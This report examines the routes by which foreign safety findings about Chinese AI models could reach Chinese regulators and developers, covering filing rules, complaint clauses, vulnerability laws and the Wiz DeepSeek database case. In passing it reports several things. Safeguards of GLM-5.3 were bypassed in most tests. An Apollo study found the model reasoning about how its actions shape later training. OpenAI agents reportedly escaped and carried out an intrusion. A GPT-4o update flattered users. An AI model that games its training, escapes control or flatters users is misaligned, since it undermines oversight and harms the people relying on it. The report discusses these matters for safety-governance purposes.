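# How Foreign Safety Findings about Chinese AI Models Can Reach Chinese Authorities

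## What a foreign safety finding is and what a route has to do

Chinese companies publish some of the most capable AI models that anyone can download. The best known of these companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which makes the GLM series. People all over the world run these models, and some people outside China test them and occasionally find alarming results. A *foreign safety finding* is evidence from outside China that a Chinese AI model or service is dangerous or insecure. A *route* is a way for the finding to get from the tester to a Chinese body that can act on it. No Chinese body has publicly taken responsibility for receiving such findings, so testers must choose among routes that officials, companies and scholars built for other purposes.

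"Safety" should be read broadly here, because Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The term covers both a leaking database and a model that helps hackers.

### Who tests Chinese models from abroad

In the US government the work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which sits inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI tests and advises. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing of July 2026, it licenses nothing, has no control over releases, and examines the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI only because those companies agreed to it. In 2026 it published assessments of at least four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3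 in July, and GLM-5.3 in September. (Officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public evaluation reports. The two July ones appeared anyway.)

Other governments do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3. On 30 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

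Private testers have also evaluated GLM-5.3. Irregular, a security research firm, had the model attempt 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic, a direct competitor of Z.ai, tested the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

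*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its present actions will affect later training. A model would need that kind of reasoning to fake good behaviour while its developers train it.

A Chinese reader will notice that most of these testers have a stake in the result. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's downloadable ones, Irregular is an AI security company, and Asia Society says CAISI's expertise ties it to "sometimes politicized" American assessments of Chinese companies. That doesn't make the results wrong. The findings of CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and the Japanese institute on GLM-5.3's hacking ability all point in the same direction, and that agreement is stronger evidence than any one of the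 four reports.

### Testing without the developer's consent

None of these testers needed Z.ai's permission. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, the trained numbers that determine its output, so anyone with enough computing power can copy, run and alter the model. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that almost all of China's models are open source.

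For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to Z.ai. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing two of the scores Z.ai had reported. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware in much the same way.

Because testers can download GLM-5.2 without speaking to its developer, they may have no arrangement with the developer and no contact there when they find a problem. When CAISI finds a problem in a model from one of the American companies on its list, it already has an arrangement with the developer and presumably a contact there.

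CAISI cautions that such a test might come out differently if run through Z.ai's own service, especially on security and safeguards. A company can add filters to the copy it hosts, so Z.ai could truthfully answer a foreign finding by saying that its own service blocks the request, even though a downloaded copy would still comply.

### Two test cases

Two hypothetical findings make the routes easier to compare. In the *service flaw*, a researcher abroad discovers a security hole in a chat service that a Chinese developer runs on its own servers. For example, anyone who types the right address might be able to open a database of users' conversations. In the *dangerous capability*, a foreign tester establishes that a downloadable Chinese model gives serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

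The dangerous capability is hardly hypothetical any more for cyberattacks, but the public evidence on biological weapons is thinner. UK AISI warns that its published tests of Chinese open-weight models cover only cyber skills and support no inference about anything else. CAISI asks the models sensitive biological questions, but it scores whether they comply and in how much detail, not whether their answers are accurate, so a wrong answer would score the same as an equally detailed correct one.

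Hosted and open-weight models differ most in what anyone can do after a flaw is found. The company behind a chat service controls the servers, so it can fix the flaw or take the whole service offline until it has. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two models from the American developer OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines.

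A developer also cannot count on the safeguards it trained into a published model. Users can switch off external filters, and they can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* states that once the weights are out, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access or withdraw the model.

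So a finding is most useful before the weights are published, and that time can be very short. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test on 23 July, which covered a reduced set of evaluations because of how the model was hosted at the time. A Chinese official who took the result seriously would have had four days to act before the planned date. Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed reported.

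Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, created the window itself by delaying the release of the model's weights. In mid-August it announced that it would hold them back for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The foreign tests described above appeared between 17 September and 30 October, well after those two weeks ended.

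After publication, four kinds of action remain. First, the developer can change later versions. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it also planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Researchers don't yet know how well this can work. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering the training data removed much of a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, along with one attempt that failed. They are less sure about hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

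Companies that host a copy can also stop serving it. That would matter because Webster estimates that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and many users will prefer to rent access. It would do little to stop an attacker who has the weights and can pay for cloud computing.

Governments can also warn users about what a model does, and the owners of vulnerable systems can repair them faster. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between leading closed models and the open-weight models that matched them on cyber tasks, and it treats that lag as time for defenders to prepare. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track, so nobody has a full list of whom to warn.

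Many of these actions don't require China's involvement. A Chinese regulator has no authority over a server in Virginia, and the American government can warn American companies without asking Beijing. The reasons for telling a Chinese body about a dangerous capability are narrower: it may be able to influence the next release, it can deal with copies hosted in China, and Chinese hospitals and power companies need the warning as much as those elsewhere do. The reason for reporting the service flaw to China is that only the developer can fix its own servers.

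### Four questions for every route

*Does it accept reports from foreigners?* A web form that requires a Chinese phone number shuts out most foreign testers, even if the regulations allow them to report. A diplomatic channel may accept reports from a foreign ministry but not from the security firm that made the finding.

How easily readers can judge the evidence depends on the finding. For the service flaw, the researcher sends the address and the steps, and a competent engineer can usually confirm the hole quickly. Confirming a dangerous capability takes far more. The reader can download the same weights as the tester, but also needs the hardware, the skill and the test itself. One of CAISI's main cyber tests, ExploitBench, is public. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack.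 A Chinese laboratory could rerun it and compare scores. But CAISI's tests of safeguards use private sets of questions. Unless CAISI shares them, the Chinese reader has to take the result on trust, and if it does share them, a developer could train its next model to pass that test.

*Can those readers order a change, or reach someone who can?* Some part of the Chinese state can order one. Webster is certain that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in them. A route's value here depends on how close its readers are to the people who make that judgment.

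*Does the sender hear back?* The tester's next step depends on a reply. Security researchers commonly keep the details of a flaw private until the owner has fixed it, and without a reply they cannot tell whether to keep waiting or warn users. With a dangerous capability, silence could mean that the developer is retraining its next model or that nobody opened the message. Moonshot announced its curbs on K3.1 Pro three months after the British and American test of K3, but a tester cannot tell from the dates whether the test had anything to do with the curbs.

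### The expertise-authority gap

The people who can judge the evidence often can't order a change. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and says that in both countries, the bodies that know most about testing models tend to lack power over them, while the bodies with power tend to lack specialists.

CAISI, the American example, can measure what a model does in great detail but cannot keep any model off the market. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House body, had a large part in drafting the June 2026 executive order on advanced AI, but its mandate is to coordinate cyber policy, not to evaluate models.

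Several members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions, test models but have no power to stop another organisation's release. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China in international AI talks, but it has neither the technical staff to assess a particular model nor the rank to direct the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that clears public AI services.

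Asia Society makes a modest claim and grants that mistrust between the two governments remains fundamental. Its evidence is mostly an account of who holds which mandate. Its main historical case is the US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which it says produced nothing lasting primarily because both sides sent generalists. MacCarthy and Schonander instead say that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. In both accounts, at least one delegation lacked people who could have assessed a model, so the gap in expertise seems real, but it is harder to say how much of the failure it explains.

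It also matters much less for the service flaw than for the dangerous model. A developer understands and controls its own servers, so the right engineer can fix a service flaw once told about it, without further authority. The developer of a dangerous model also has the expertise and can change what it publishes next, but it may lack a reason to hold back while its competitors keep releasing models. Z.ai accepted a two-week delay. A six-month delay would probably require an order from a government official who understood the finding.

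## The Cyberspace Administration's filing system and the other bodies with power over a model

The obvious place to look for such an official is the CAC, which keeps the register of AI services open to the Chinese public. To get onto the register, a company tests its own service, submits the paperwork to a cyberspace office and receives a number, a process called *filing*. The system exists mainly to control what chatbots tell Chinese users, and its drafters probably gave little thought to foreign testers. But it includes inspection powers, penalties and complaint clauses, and on paper anyone can use some of the complaint clauses.

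### Who files, and with whom

The oldest part of the system is a set of rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. The rules can apply to chatbots because the definition in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), DigiChina's English translation, covers generative technology as well as news feeds and search rankings. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or can mobilise people, which roughly means that many users could form opinions or organise through it. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must submit its name, the kind of service and algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to make public.

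Rules on synthetic content followed in January 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law-firm overview, explains that these rules extend the filing duty to companies that supply the underlying technology, so a developer that only provides the model behind somebody else's app may also have to file.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in an unofficial English text from AGORA, came into force on 15 August 2023. Article 17 repeats the public-opinion test and requires providers that meet it to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The CAC also keeps a separate register of generative AI services under the measures, although they don't mention one.

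Companies apply through their local cyberspace office. For an algorithm filing, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a number and publish the entry if the documents are complete, or to explain the refusal if they are not. Read literally, this rule only requires a check that the documents are complete. The interim measures set no deadline or standard for approval for the generative AI register, so reviewers there have more room to ask questions and take their time.

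### What the provider tests

A national standard, GB/T 45654, sets out the content of the security assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The English version is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The standard is recommended, as the T indicates, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped to draft it, as did the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT/CC, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

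The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from subversion and separatism to pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven infringe other people's rights, such as privacy or reputation. The remaining two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

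The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each political and discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others, and update it every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, some of them about China's political system, history and martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political.

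Help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is not among the 31 risks. An assessor could count it under "endangering national security", the promotion of terrorism or harm to another person's health, but it would barely affect the score. Suppose a provider treats instructions for growing a pathogen as harm to health and writes the minimum 20 questions on that risk. If the test sample has the same proportions as a bank of 2,000 questions, a model that gave full instructions every time would lose one percentage point. A 90 per cent pass mark is therefore a poor one for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, though it is reasonable for a chatbot that sometimes embarrasses its provider.

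The standard covers the service flaw in more detail. It requires providers to audit their code regularly, repair vulnerabilities, check their models for hidden backdoors, watch for attempts to steal data through the model, and reassess the service after any important update.

In a review of its translations up to December 2025, CSET concluded that the Chinese standards reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also concluded that it was unclear how closely companies rushing to develop new models would follow the standards.

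### What a filing number permits

A company with a filing number can offer its service to the public in mainland China, and it must display the number and the model's name in the product. An app that calls a model already on the register needs only to register with the local office. App stores have become part of the system too. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) describes a new page where developers can submit declarations for generative AI apps in the mainland.

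By 31 October 2026 the register held 1,245 services, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC added 133 services in September and October alone, an average of more than two a day. At that pace, it seems unlikely that each one gets weeks of specialist testing.

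The rules of 2026 mostly cover new kinds of product. Measures on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, came into force in July, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. In May the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks and require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent and at recovering from it.

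An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. The January issue of Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) calls it a foundation for AI governance. The law's article on AI declares a state policy of supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision. It contains no procedure for testers to report their findings.

### Can a foreigner complain?

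Article 30 of the 2022 algorithm rules provides the broadest reporting route. It lets "any organization or individual" that discovers a violation complain to the cyberspace offices, which must handle the complaint promptly. The article states no citizenship or residence requirement.

Article 18 of the interim measures gives a similar right to "users", meaning organisations and individuals that use generative AI services to generate content. Under that definition, a researcher in London who has typed a question into DeepSeek's chatbot is a user, but one who has only run DeepSeek's weights on her own server probably isn't, because she has not used the service.

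It is unclear whether any foreign tester has tried either clause. Both cover breaches of rules, so the sender has to say which rule was broken. That is easy for a leaking database, since Article 7 of the algorithm rules requires providers to protect data and respond to security incidents. For a model that writes attack code, the best fit is probably Article 8, which forbids algorithmic models that violate laws or ethics. Its examples are addiction and excessive consumption, so an official would have to read it broadly to apply it to attack code.

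Neither clause entitles the sender to a reply, but Article 15 of the interim measures requires providers to accept reports from the public and tell the sender the outcome. Providers must also run an easy-to-use complaint portal and publish their time limits for responding. Under the national standard, their monitoring staff should collect and analyse complaints from third parties.

A finding sent only to the company might still reach the authorities, because Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the relevant departments. But a company could argue that exploit code isn't illegal content, since security staff routinely write it for legitimate reasons.

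The same article creates a risk for testers. A provider that discovers users doing something illegal with its service must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, and report to the authorities. Testing a model's safeguards mostly means asking for things it should refuse, so a foreign researcher who does this through a Chinese chat service could be reported to the regulator as an offender. A researcher who runs downloaded weights avoids this risk but may no longer count as a user with a right to complain under Article 18.

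### What the CAC can do with a finding

Officials who take a complaint seriously can require the provider to explain its training data, model and algorithms and to give them technical help. They can also assess the algorithm and set a deadline for repairs. An inspector could therefore ask Z.ai to rerun a foreign test on its own service and explain the result.

If the company refuses to make corrections, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend the service. The 2022 rules also provide for fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum, about $14,000, would be small for a leading AI company. However, the interim measures also refer to the penalties in the cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws.

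Neither text provides for reopening a filing when new evidence appears. The authorities can cancel a filing if the provider obtained it by hiding relevant circumstances or submitting false material, or if the service has closed or lost its licence. A foreign finding would therefore support cancellation if it showed that the company knew of a danger and omitted it from the filing. This would be hard to prove from abroad, and suspension is the more realistic threat. Officials must also keep the company's commercial secrets, so a tester who asks about the outcome may hear nothing even if the complaint succeeded.

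The CAC may not be able to judge the evidence. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, says that China urgently needs regular professional testing of AI guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators.

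A foreign test could in principle serve as the third-party assessment. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments and include a role for evaluation bodies and security researchers in testing and auditing open models. This is encouraging for independent testers, but permission to test a model doesn't oblige any official to read the results.

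### Weights fall largely outside the system

The interim measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research institutions that develop a model without offering it to the public there. Posting weights on Hugging Face is not obviously a service to the Chinese public.

Because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also run services in China, the CAC can order each company to filter, retrain or suspend the copy of its model on its own servers. A Chinese cloud company that sells the public access to the same weights also counts as a provider, because the definition includes programmable interfaces. If a foreign host serves the model to people in China, the CAC can have the service blocked there. These powers could remove a dangerous model from most mainland services, but every copy abroad would keep running.

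Experts close to the CAC understand this problem. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national standards committee TC260 wrote under the CAC's guidance, acknowledges that safeguards can be removed from open models and that no one can repair every copy. It also lists the spread of hacking ability to people with little technical skill as a risk, and it describes tests in which advanced models completed simulated multi-stage attacks. Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 produced the same kind of result. A tester who sent such a finding to these experts would not have to persuade them that the danger exists.

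But the law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that the framework isn't compulsory, though regulators can use it as a yardstick (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The interviewer pointed out that it also sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Those limits apply to users and don't stop a developer from publishing a model.

Chinese officials also have reasons not to restrict open weights. Developers argue that defenders can inspect and adapt open models, and Hugging Face provided a good example. It said it used GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. An official who receives a report that a Chinese model is unusually good at hacking might see that partly as a strength.

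### What the CAC punishes

The CAC's enforcement record is large and mostly about content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives the results of a national campaign as of 2 September: authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content that harms minors. (Merits & Tree's July issue gives a figure of more than 14,000 AI products for the first phase alone, so the two counts must cover different things.)

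Xinhua reports that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and output. It mentions no fines against them. The campaign suggests that the CAC can get China's largest technology companies to change their systems when it cares about a subject. However, the campaign's published targets did not include hacking or biology.

The duty to label AI-generated content is also one of the main drivers of enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) names two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, that the CAC sanctioned for labelling violations that year. That report comes from a minor news site and deserves some caution.

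A criminal court imposed the harshest penalty. In January 2026 an appeal court heard a case that Merits & Tree's January issue describes as the first in China in which an AI service provider received a criminal sentence over pornographic content.

### The other bodies

Other parts of the state could act where the CAC can't or won't. Article 16 of the interim measures lists eight fields of government that share supervision of generative AI. Under Article 21, the competent departments can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service. The table covers the bodies that matter most for a foreign safety finding.

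| Body | What it can order | Value for a foreign finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Corrections, suspensions and fines under the algorithm rules | High for the service flaw, since it also collects vulnerability reports |
| Ministry of Public Security | The same penalties, plus police penalties and criminal investigations | High if someone has already used the flaw or the model to commit a crime |
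| Ministry of State Security | No named role in the algorithm rules or the interim measures | Potentially high for threats to infrastructure, but a difficult correspondent for a foreign tester |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body | Corrections or suspensions within its own field; it also has a part in preparing an AI law | Mostly for future rules |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Corrections or suspensions within its own field | Indirect, through research policy |
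| Foreign Ministry | Nothing that binds a developer | Carries messages between governments |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party body above the CAC | Can set the line for the CAC and the ministries | Possibly decisive, but it has no public entrance |

In April 2026, MIIT and other departments also issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI work. *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduces them in machine translation.

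On 13 September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. A downloadable Chinese model with similar hacking skills would be available to the same attackers. His ministry therefore has a reason to care about a foreign finding on such a model, though it might not trust the sender.

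The party commission is closer to the CAC than it appears in the table. The CAC and the commission's office are one organisation with two names, both of which appear at the foot of its website. A finding that convinced senior CAC officials would therefore be only a few steps from the party leadership, whereas a complaint to a local office starts much lower in the hierarchy.

Neither the algorithm rules nor the interim measures explicitly gives any of these bodies the power to stop a company from publishing weights. If Webster is right that the government can stop a release anyway, it presumably does so under broader security laws or by informally telling the company not to publish, for example by telephone. A general AI law could make the power explicit. According to Merits & Tree's July issue, the planning commission said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on such a law. In August,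 Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into AI legislation.

### The two test cases

A researcher who found the service flaw would write to the company's complaint portal first. If the company did nothing, she could complain to the cyberspace office where it is based (Beijing for Moonshot and Z.ai, Zhejiang province for DeepSeek). The complaint should be in Chinese and cite the duty to protect data. The office can order a repair or suspend the service until the company makes one. The main risk is that the complaint sits unread among reports of pornography and fake news. China's separate rules on software vulnerabilities offer a more direct path for this kind of flaw, so the CAC is more useful for putting pressure on a company that doesn't answer.

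A complaint about the dangerous capability would probably stop at the same local office. Its staff would have to decide whether hacking ability breaks any rule they enforce. If it did, they would naturally test the company's own chat service next, where extra filters might block the request. If the filters blocked it, the company would pass, and the office could close the case with the weights still online.

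The duty to handle complaints promptly has no fixed deadline. This makes the problem worse, because a warning like the one about Kimi K3 would leave officials only four days to act.

The CAC's strongest influence over a developer comes from its power over the developer's next product. A company that wants to offer a new chat service in China has a strong reason to agree if the regulator asks it to delay releasing the weights for a few months. The request would probably be informal, and the foreign tester, like the public, would see only that the release was late.

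## Reporting to the developer, the vulnerability databases and the emergency bodies

Testers can write to the company that runs the service or made the model without going to a regulator first. This is usually the quickest way to report an ordinary security hole. In a well-documented case from January 2025, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database of users' conversations open to the internet.

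### The exposed DeepSeek database

Soon after DeepSeek became famous, Wiz researchers set out to check how well it protected its systems. They first listed about 30 DeepSeek addresses that anyone could reach from the internet. Most were harmless, such as the chatbot page and the documentation for programmers. Two had unusual ports open, which according to Wiz led to a database with no password. Anyone who found the database could run commands on it from a web browser.

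Wiz's researchers found the database within minutes. It held more than a million lines of logs dating from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An attacker could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might have copied other files from the server. Wiz says its researchers ran no intrusive queries beyond listing the contents.

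Wiz's staff didn't know whom to contact at DeepSeek, a young company in China, so they wrote to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could find, according to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security* (2025). Somebody locked the exposed database within 30 minutes of the messages. Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, said it took less than an hour, according to Deccan Herald's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, says cyber firm Wiz*. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* reports that Wiz never received a reply.

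DeepSeek closed the database in half an hour, which is very fast for a company with no obvious contact for security reports. It helped that any engineer who opened the message could check the address and see the problem, and that somebody at DeepSeek had the power to fix it. The lack of a reply did little harm because Wiz could see from outside that the database was no longer accessible. Luttwak suspected that others had found it first, since it was so easy to find, though Engadget reports no evidence that anyone had.

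One success is weak evidence of how DeepSeek would treat the next report. The technology press was watching the company that week, and the sender was a well-known security firm. A lone researcher reporting a subtler flaw might wait much longer. None of these accounts mentions a Chinese authority.

### Who takes reports at the Chinese developers

It is easier for a researcher to work out where to send a report at the largest companies. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have for years run security response centres that take reports of ordinary security flaws from outsiders, often for a reward. The centres developed around shopping, search and messaging, so their staff know how to handle a leaking database but may not know what to do with a report that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen.

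The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an advocacy group's graded comparison of nine companies, looked for programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws in a model's behaviour. The most common such flaw is a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round the safeguards. As of 3 June 2026, the researchers had identified no such public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and the index doesn't cover Moonshot. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. The French developer Mistral had no programme either, and xAI's programme excludes model behaviour.

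A company that pays no bounty may still read the reports it receives, so the index is better evidence about incentives than about access. It also offers some clues about which companies might answer. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to complete the institute's survey, in which it acknowledged that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before releasing GLM-5. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, though it has not published the safety framework that signatories promised. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did none of these things. The institute also cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval, and a company under that instruction might be cautious about foreign researchers too. A finding about a GLM model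 therefore seems more likely to get an answer than one about a DeepSeek model.

The lack of a place to report dangerous behaviour is an industry-wide weakness. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies worldwide. They found that 96 (36%) had no public reporting channel, although the share was only 8% among companies that provide models. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

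Among those 48, all nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data welcomed reports of it. Of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, eight ruled them out. Ten policies accepted reports of harmful output and 12 excluded them. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Other companies objected that such reports showed no measurable effect on security, or described something they could not fix directly. Security teams look for a victim and a possible fix. The service flaw has both, so almost any company would accept a report of it. The dangerous capability has not yet harmed anyone, and it cannot be fixed once the weights are released.

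The research organisation FAR.AI, which found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro, tells developers about flaws that they can patch and shares the others with the wider community (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). A flaw in published weights usually can't be patched, so the developer may learn of it when everybody else does.

### The 2021 vulnerability rules

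If the tester writes to the developer, her report may reach people she didn't intend it for. In July 2021 MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued provisions on security vulnerabilities in "network products", which came into force that September. According to Duan and Xie (2021), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, the CAC coordinates, MIIT has general supervision and directly oversees the telecoms and internet industries, and the Ministry of Public Security pursues people who exploit flaws to commit crimes.

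The rules cover companies that provide hardware or software, companies that operate networks, and anyone who looks for, collects or publishes flaws. Providers and operators must keep a channel open for vulnerability reports and store logs of those reports for at least six months, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. Yet the duty had been in force for more than three years when Wiz had to message DeepSeek's staff on LinkedIn. DeepSeek either had no such channel or had one that an experienced foreign security firm could not find.

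Once a vendor knows of a flaw in its product, it has two days to tell MIIT. English-language accounts disagree about who has this duty. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* places it on vendors, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) on network operators, and the introduction to a Lawfare podcast on researchers. The Record is correct, because Article 7, which sets the deadline, applies to the providers of network products. Article 8 requires network operators to verify and repair flaws in their own systems promptly, but it sets no two-day deadline for informing the ministry.

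The difference matters for AI developers because the same company usually both supplies products and operates a network. DeepSeek's phone app and the code it publishes for running its models are software products, while its chat service looks more like a network that it operates. On that reading, DeepSeek must report a flaw in the app to MIIT within two days, but did not have to report the open database, which resulted from a mistake in how it had set up its own servers. A Chinese lawyer might advise reporting it anyway, since companies don't get into trouble for telling the ministry too much. MIIT and the police ministry can, however, penalise suppliers that fail to fix or report flaws, as the law firm Garrigues notes.

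Companies also learned early what MIIT expects. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software, which most security researchers would consider correct. Chinese media reported that December that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership on its threat-sharing platform for six months because the company had not informed the ministry promptly. A Chinese developer that receives a foreign report today will remember that suspension.

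So a foreign report about a Chinese software product should reach the state automatically, provided the developer obeys the law. Someone who wants the authorities to know can write to one engineer instead of a ministry, and MIIT will then receive the report in Chinese, from a company it already knows, with the technical details checked.

Sending information about flaws out of China is harder. People covered by the rules may not give information about undisclosed flaws to "overseas organizations or individuals" other than the product's maker, according to ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security*. They also may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and MIIT, according to the German site B2B Cyber Security. Garrigues reports that platforms that collect flaws must keep the details confidential and need official approval to publish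 around important national events.

The rules don't reach a researcher in London who discusses her own discovery with colleagues, but they could easily affect the engineer in Hangzhou who receives her report. Suppose that while confirming the flaw, he notices the same weakness in another company's component. He can tell that company, but he takes a legal risk if he tells her. Similarly, Chinese co-authors may have to stop sharing results with a foreign tester once the results become serious. This is one reason a developer who has taken a report seriously may send only a short thank-you, or nothing.

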